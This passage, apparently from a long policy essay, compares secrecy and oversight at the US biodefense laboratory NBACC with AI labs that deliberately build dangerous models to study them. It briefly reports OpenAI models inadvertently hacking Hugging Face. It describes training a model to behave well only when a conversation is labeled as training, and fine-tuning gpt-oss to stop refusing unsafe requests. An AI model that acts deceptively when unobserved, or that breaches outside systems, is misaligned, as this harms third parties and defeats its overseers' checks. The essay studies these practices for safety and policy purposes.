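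This was an improvement on the piecemeal legal reviews of the 1990s. But a Category 3 project could still go ahead with more signatures, which the members could give. All seven of the advisory board's questions also asked what a project was intended to do, so the Australians who accidentally made mousepox lethal could have answered no to the question about making an agent more harmful. Only the duty to report later concerns would have caught the result.

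By July 2007 the group had met four times and reviewed hundreds of the department's projects, or dozens per meeting. That pace is workable if nearly all the projects were for vaccines, detectors and masks. Outsiders could not tell whether they were, because the department did not publish how many projects fell into each category or whether the group had ever rejected one.

### Who could look in from outside

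Everyone in the review group answered to the secretary whose department ran the research. The Congressional Research Service reported that some arms control experts wanted a review by several agencies, or one run from the White House, to separate the legal judgment from the department's budget and programmes. Tucker had proposed something similar in 2004.

In mid-2007 a presidential directive created an interagency review group. Okutani could learn little about its membership or procedures because the government did not circulate the directive. The group may have answered Tucker's criticism, but it could hardly reassure a foreign government that knew nothing about it.

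Other outsiders could see more of the work but had less power over it. The National Academies committee that examined the risk assessment could judge its method but not its findings. Another Academies committee advised on NBACC's science but not on compliance. In 2007 Battelle set up a scientific council to review all of NBACC's work. Its members could say that a project worried them or might worry others, but they had no authority to recommend changes. Battelle did not announce their names. The department also promised a local biosafety committee, which would normally include residents, but the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear what part the committee would play in assessing research.

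Okutani concluded that the government had learned much more about its own research but outsiders had learned little. She called the internal scrutiny "tremendously commendable". For comparison, she quoted Huxsoll, the former commander of the Army's institute, who believed that "selective openness is unacceptable". His institute had tested treatments with Argentine and African partners. Okutani found it hard to imagine China, for example, letting American scientists give its citizens experimental drugs from a classified programme.

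### How much was secret

Okutani's sources told her in 2007 that the vast majority of the work was unclassified, although earlier plans had called for a wholly classified laboratory. A few projects were "born classified" because they drew on intelligence, and officials could classify the results of other projects if they exposed a weakness.

The plans and the later account can be reconciled, since an unclassified experiment can take place in a secure building among people with clearances. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department expected only 20 to 25 per cent of the contractor's staff to need top-secret clearances at first, though staffing figures are weak evidence about the research itself.

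In one case, NBACC's researchers found a threat to the water supply that a small change in existing standards could remove. The Department of Homeland Security passed the finding to the Department of Agriculture, which revised the standards without explaining why. Publishing the reason before the standards changed would have helped an attacker. The case supports keeping a particular result secret, at least until the problem is fixed, but it does not require hiding the project's existence.

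Patrick Fitch, the laboratory's director, seemed to accept that distinction. In May 2008 he told an audience in Washington that most of the research would be unclassified and that he was working on a policy to list every project publicly, even where some results stayed secret. He also said NBACC would not "create threats in order to study them". The Federation of American Scientists' *NBACC director says they will not create threats at lab* (2008) welcomed this as a change from Korch's presentation and suggested waiting to see whether it came true.

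Fitch's sentence sounds different from earlier official statements. In the 2006 article that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, current and former NBACC officials said there was little choice but to make real biological weapons if they wanted to know the worst that could happen. The policy may have changed, or Fitch may have meant what Parker had meant, since a scientist who copies another country's strain could say that the threat already existed. The checklist still left a way for such a project to go ahead. Fitch's statement was good news, but it was a director's description of his laboratory and fell well short of the presidential renunciation that Tucker had wanted.

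### What the laboratory did

The Department of Homeland Security had hoped to finish the NBACC building in 2008. In November of that year, it said the building would be completed in March 2009 at a cost of $143 million, and that the centre would eventually have 150 staff and cost $50 million a year to run. In September 2011, NBACC received approval to work with the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins.

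By 2007 the forensic centre, working in borrowed space at the Army's institute, had already processed thousands of samples for the FBI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2013 it contributed to more than 45 federal investigations. Daniel Gerstein, a former acting head of the department's science directorate, recalled that in 2001 the government sent samples to 12 laboratories and waited months for results. He said in 2017 that NBACC could do the same analyses in a couple of days.

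NBACC's best-known threat characterization work dealt with natural outbreaks. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, its scientists measured how long the virus lasted on different surfaces and tested ways of cleaning it up. At a White House briefing in April 2020, a department official presented their findings on the COVID-19 virus, including that summer sunlight cut its survival on surfaces from hours to minutes.

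Both studies needed a high-containment laboratory that could quickly find out how a pathogen behaves outside the body, which a weapon designer would also want to know. The studies are good evidence that threat characterization can help the public, but much weaker evidence for the disputed part of the programme, because the scientists studied naturally occurring viruses and the government announced the results.

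In 2017 the Trump administration proposed closing NBACC. Its defenders, including Gerstein, talked mostly about identifying a pathogen quickly after an attack and handling outbreaks. Few said much about predicting new weapons. Congress kept the laboratory open.

Battelle has run NBACC throughout. Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million to Manage Biodefense Center* reported that the 2015 contract could last ten years if Battelle earned the extensions. Defense Daily later reported that the Government Accountability Office had rejected a rival bidder's protest. HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contract records, showed on 30 June 2026 that the department had committed $469 million of a possible $533 million. That averages about $44 million a year, somewhat less than the department had expected in 2008. The record listed 21 July 2026 as the last day for placing orders.

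The department does not seem to be winding the laboratory down. In September 2025 it ordered upgrades and repairs worth up to $2.2 million, according to HigherGov. Officials also planned to give Battelle the next ten-year contract without competition, according to OrangeSlices AI's trade report *DHS announces intent to re-award $480M National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*.

### Declarations and accusations

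The United States includes NBACC in its yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, as critics had asked, whereas it left out the three secret projects of the 1990s. The declarations, which it now publishes, list the laboratory among the national biodefense facilities and give the size of its containment space and a general description of its research. The 2005 directive probably helped, since it expressly covered confidence-building measures as well as treaties.

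Still, other governments learn little about a laboratory's most sensitive projects from a declaration that it exists. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC confidence-building measures* that many countries' declarations are not public and that hardly anyone analyses them.

Critics had also predicted that other states would see American threat characterization as offensive, and some states have made accusations. From 2020 Chinese officials suggested that COVID-19 might have come from Fort Detrick, and in 2021 China asked the World Health Organization to investigate the base. The officials offered no good evidence and pointed mainly to the Army's institute, where federal inspectors had halted work in 2019 over safety failures, including in its treatment of wastewater. Those failures do not connect the institute to the virus.

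Russia's formal complaint in 2022 concerned laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. Russia took it to the UN Security Council and asked for an investigation under the treaty. Later, at a meeting of the treaty's members, the United States called the claims false and noted that Russia had won only two of the nine votes it needed, including its own.

These episodes are weak evidence for the critics' forecast, because Moscow had accused Fort Detrick long before NBACC existed. In the 1980s Soviet propagandists spread the story that American scientists had made the AIDS virus there, although the Army's programme was open at the time. A government can evidently make such an accusation whether the laboratory is open or secret. Secrecy probably matters more to undecided countries, because it leaves them less evidence for judging whether the accusation is true.

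It is harder to tell whether other states have copied NBACC's work. Since 2021 the State Department has judged that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, but Russia inherited the Soviet programme, so its present activity need not be a response to NBACC. A state that did copy NBACC's secret work would have good reason to hide it, and outsiders know too little about either country's classified projects to compare them.

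### The Ivins case

Tucker had feared trusted insiders more than outside thieves. In *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, Mauroni (2026), who was a Pentagon analyst at the time, recalls that many people in October 2001 suspected al-Qaeda of sending the anthrax letters. The FBI eventually settled on Bruce Ivins as its suspect. He had spent years working on anthrax vaccines at the Army's institute and had helped investigators examine evidence from the letters.

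Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. Investigators had linked the spores genetically to a flask in his care, and the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone. In 2011 another National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence was consistent with that link but could not by itself establish where the spores came from. Other people also had access to the flask, and the rest of the evidence was circumstantial, such as his unexplained late hours in the laboratory. The FBI may well have been right, but the evidence does not prove it.

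If it was right, the case exposes a gap in the review that Chertoff set up. The compliance office examined projects, and Ivins's official project was a vaccine, which is clearly defensive work. None of the 22 questions concerned the person doing the work. Background checks were supposed to cover that, and a panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a clearance.

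The number of people who could do what Ivins allegedly did has since grown. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later counted more than 14,000 scientists permitted to work with the most closely regulated agents, up from about 11,000 in 2004. More than 7,200 of them were allowed to work with anthrax.

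## AI laboratories that build dangerous capabilities to study them, 2023–2026

An AI developer normally tests the model it plans to sell. Such a test can miss a flaw that appears only after release, and it cannot show what an outsider might turn the model into. Some researchers therefore deliberately make a more dangerous model to study it. Their reasoning resembles that of the 1942 committee, which held that defence required knowledge of the offence, and it also leaves open how much of that knowledge defence requires.

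### Planting a flaw

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, posted *Model Organisms of Misalignment* online. It proposed deliberately creating misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, in order to study them. The researchers worried most about a model that behaves well while people are checking it and differently afterwards, but they admitted that there was almost no strong evidence of this happening. They called the examples they wanted to create "model organisms", the biologists' term for species such as mice that stand in for others in the laboratory.

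In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model to pursue an unwanted goal, such as telling users that it hates them. They label each conversation as training or real use, and tell the model what the labels mean. Then they train it in the usual way, by rewarding helpful and harmless answers, but let it reason first on a private scratchpad that does not affect the reward. Finally, they switch the label to real use. If the model returns to the unwanted goal, it has learned to behave well only when a conversation is labeled as training, and the scratchpad may show its reasoning.

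Because the researchers supply the bad goal, a success would prove only that a model can behave this way. They planned to give less and less help in later experiments. A model that developed the behaviour under ordinary training would be stronger evidence, and one that developed it despite its trainers' efforts to prevent it would be stronger still. Models with a known flaw are also useful for testing tools meant to find flaws, because the results can be checked against what is already known.

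The researchers argued that the work would make people safer whatever it found. If misaligned models were hard to produce, the problem was probably easier than they had feared. If such models were easy to produce, the researchers would have evidence to show governments and other companies. The first argument is less convincing than the second, because failure to produce a misaligned model might only mean that nobody had found the right training or, as the researchers acknowledged, that a model was already deceptive enough to hide the behaviour from the test.

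The researchers also answered the objection that they would be building dangerous models. The best models of 2023 still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without help, and the researchers planned only to adjust existing models. They recommended starting early, with the smallest models that could show a given flaw.

This was a good answer in 2023, but it is much weaker now. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Training a model like that to deceive would be far riskier than training a small one to do so. Researchers can still use small models, but they may then learn less about large ones.

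### Training a model for harm

OpenAI went further in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Because the company could not take the model back after release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues first tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

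Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterward it refused almost none of them and was about as capable as before. They also trained one version on biological questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

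OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It outscored human experts on long written answers but not at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, helped to run four more tests. On average the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

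The cybersecurity training hardly helped. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching software for flaws in private, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

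These results gave OpenAI a better basis for its decision than testing the ordinary model would have, since that model scored zero on one biology test only because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

They were less certain how dangerous the model could become in absolute terms. They conceded that an attacker might do better with more varied data, better tools or the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers can also apply methods developed later to the same downloaded model. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

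### Finding weaknesses and withholding them

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

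The company handled its next findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

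The companies said they ran such tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act. They did not say that anyone had trained a model to be harmful, and the ability may simply have come with general progress. The researchers had to protect a piece of knowledge as well as a model.

By then the government was already trying to control the work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and could not determine whether the proposals would become formal rules. *The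 NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

### AI and gain-of-function research

Several writers have compared this kind of AI work with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the same term for training an AI system to be harmful. It says researchers can learn something useful this way, but warns that they might uncover capabilities much worse than they expected, and considers the work prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, uses the biological history to argue for firmer regulation of AI in general.

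Contributors to AI safety forums have argued about the comparison too. The best argument against it is that an engineered pathogen might never exist if no laboratory made it, whereas AI companies will keep building more capable models whatever safety researchers do. Some of those models may become deceptive without anyone intending it, and refusing to study deception in a small model would not prevent that. This is a good reason to study flaws that ordinary training might produce, but a weaker one to train a model in a dangerous skill, unless attackers could easily do the same, as they could with gpt-oss.

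American policy treats biological research and AI research very differently. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new oversight framework was in place, and the government later prohibited support for defined kinds of it. AI companies mostly pay for their own experiments, so an equivalent funding ban would barely affect them.

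None of these writers discusses NBACC, so the comparison that follows is not theirs.

### Known threats and imagined ones

Parker's rule was that NBACC needed validated information about a threat before recreating it. This would have ruled out the 2023 proposal for model organisms, because the researchers had almost no evidence that the flaw they wanted to reproduce existed anywhere. Removing the refusals from gpt-oss would have passed, because people had already posted "uncensored" versions of other open-weight models. Training the model further in biology was more speculative, since it assumed a hypothetical attacker with a large budget. The cryptographic weaknesses required no guess about anyone's plans, because they were already in the mathematics and any sufficiently good codebreaker could find them.

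But the rule suits AI less well than biology. NBACC could usually wait safely for evidence, because a modified pathogen cannot infect anyone until someone makes it. A model might become deceptive without anyone planning it, and the first clear evidence could come from a product that millions of people already use.

Mirror-imaging is also a problem for AI researchers. Wallace and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker OpenAI's own best training methods to estimate the worst that a sophisticated attacker could do. Most real attackers would have poorer methods, but one who tried something quite different could still surprise the researchers.

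Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in an attack, and others also rely on such tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. It was uncertain what such tests imply about real biological risk.

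A more basic problem with model organisms, which the Anthropic researchers conceded, is that a planted flaw might work differently from one that arose by itself, so a remedy for the first might fail on the second. They suggested producing the same behaviour in many ways and looking for conclusions that held for all of them. NBACC was better off, at least with known threats, because a scientist with a sample of a foreign strain can check a copy against it. In 2023 nobody had a naturally deceptive model to compare with the artificial ones.

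### Theft and accidents

A thief would gain less from the altered gpt-oss than from an enhanced pathogen. The original model is free to download, so the theft would mainly save the cost of the extra training. OpenAI did not release the altered versions and published only an outline of how it made them. A small model deliberately trained to deceive would be of little use to a criminal. But a thief can copy a model endlessly at almost no cost, and nobody can recover every copy.

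The cryptographic findings are easier still to steal, because an employee could memorize the main idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. These precautions are sensible but do not solve the problem that the Ivins case raised, since some insiders must have access. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and points out that the companies are responsible for their own security.

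A model can also cause harm without being stolen. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner. The newspaper does not attribute the breach to deliberately harmful training, but the breach still weakens the 2023 proposal's assurance that a harmful model is safe enough as long as nobody releases it. The nearest equivalent at NBACC would be an accidental release, which its staff try to prevent with sealed rooms and filtered air. An AI agent is harder to isolate because it often needs a connection to other computers to be useful.

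### Who checks the work

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level. Like the review at the Department of Homeland Security, this one was internal, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model. But OpenAI published its scores and a list of the study's weaknesses, and brought in SecureBio for some of the testing. The department had been far less open about its own reviews.

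Outside testing of this kind depends largely on the companies' goodwill. The non-profit SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what testers may examine, and that nobody has to act on the findings. It wants the federal government to require independent evaluations. SecureBio would presumably get more work as a result, but it also knows from experience how the present arrangement works.

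Some states have begun to regulate large AI developers. California has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's 2026 law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

NBACC never had to accept independent oversight of this kind, so in this respect AI companies will soon face stricter rules than the laboratory did. The timing is less strict, however, because an annual audit may come months after a risky experiment, whereas Homeland Security staff had to assess each NBACC project before anyone approved its funding. California and New York rely on publication and reporting, and do not require a company to seek permission before it trains a harmful model for research.

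The government may also be reviewing AI models more than the public knows. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone has announced, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA has the technical skill to do this, but because its reviews are secret, they can't reassure outsiders any more than the interagency biodefense group's reviews could.

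### Secrecy and rivals

Officials originally meant NBACC's work to be secret unless there was a reason to publish it. AI researchers have mostly treated publication as the default. Anthropic published the July attacks, which put no working system at risk, and withheld the December findings, which concerned cryptography in use. That is close to the policy Patrick Fitch described for NBACC in 2008, when he hoped to list every project and keep only some results secret.

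Such a result is harder to keep secret in cryptography, though. When NBACC found a threat to the water supply, one department could change the standards without explaining why. But thousands of organizations have to replace their own encryption, and they need to know there is a reason to hurry. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

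Outsiders had no way to check this. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity specialist Soghoian (2026) complains that the government named no algorithms and that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. One cryptographer soon tried to infer the affected algorithms from those the NSA had flagged in its advice. Soghoian fears that frightened organizations will replace their systems too quickly and break them. He thinks the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. They could do that without publishing the attacks, though even a careful description might help a skilled attacker decide where to look.

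Other states could accuse the United States of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but no treaty bans making a harmful AI model in order to study it. Rival states also have little reason to be alarmed by model organisms or the gpt-oss study, since they can read about both and use the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Companies are already competing to sell more capable models, and a safety experiment on a small model probably adds little to that competition.

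The cryptography research is much more likely to create a security dilemma. A foreign government can see that American companies have found weaknesses in widely used codes, reported them to the American government and kept the details secret, and that the NSA, the country's code-breaking agency, wants to see any further discoveries first. The NSA's advice to adopt stronger encryption quickly is good evidence of a defensive purpose, because stronger encryption would make the weaknesses less useful for spying. But the switch will take years in many places, and a rival may suspect that the NSA will read what it can in the meantime.

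Stopping the research has its own risks. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, because there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the agency's sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In 2004, when Tucker urged the United States to give up making more harmful pathogens, he could argue that terrorists were years away from making their own, but American AI companies cannot count on nearly as much time.
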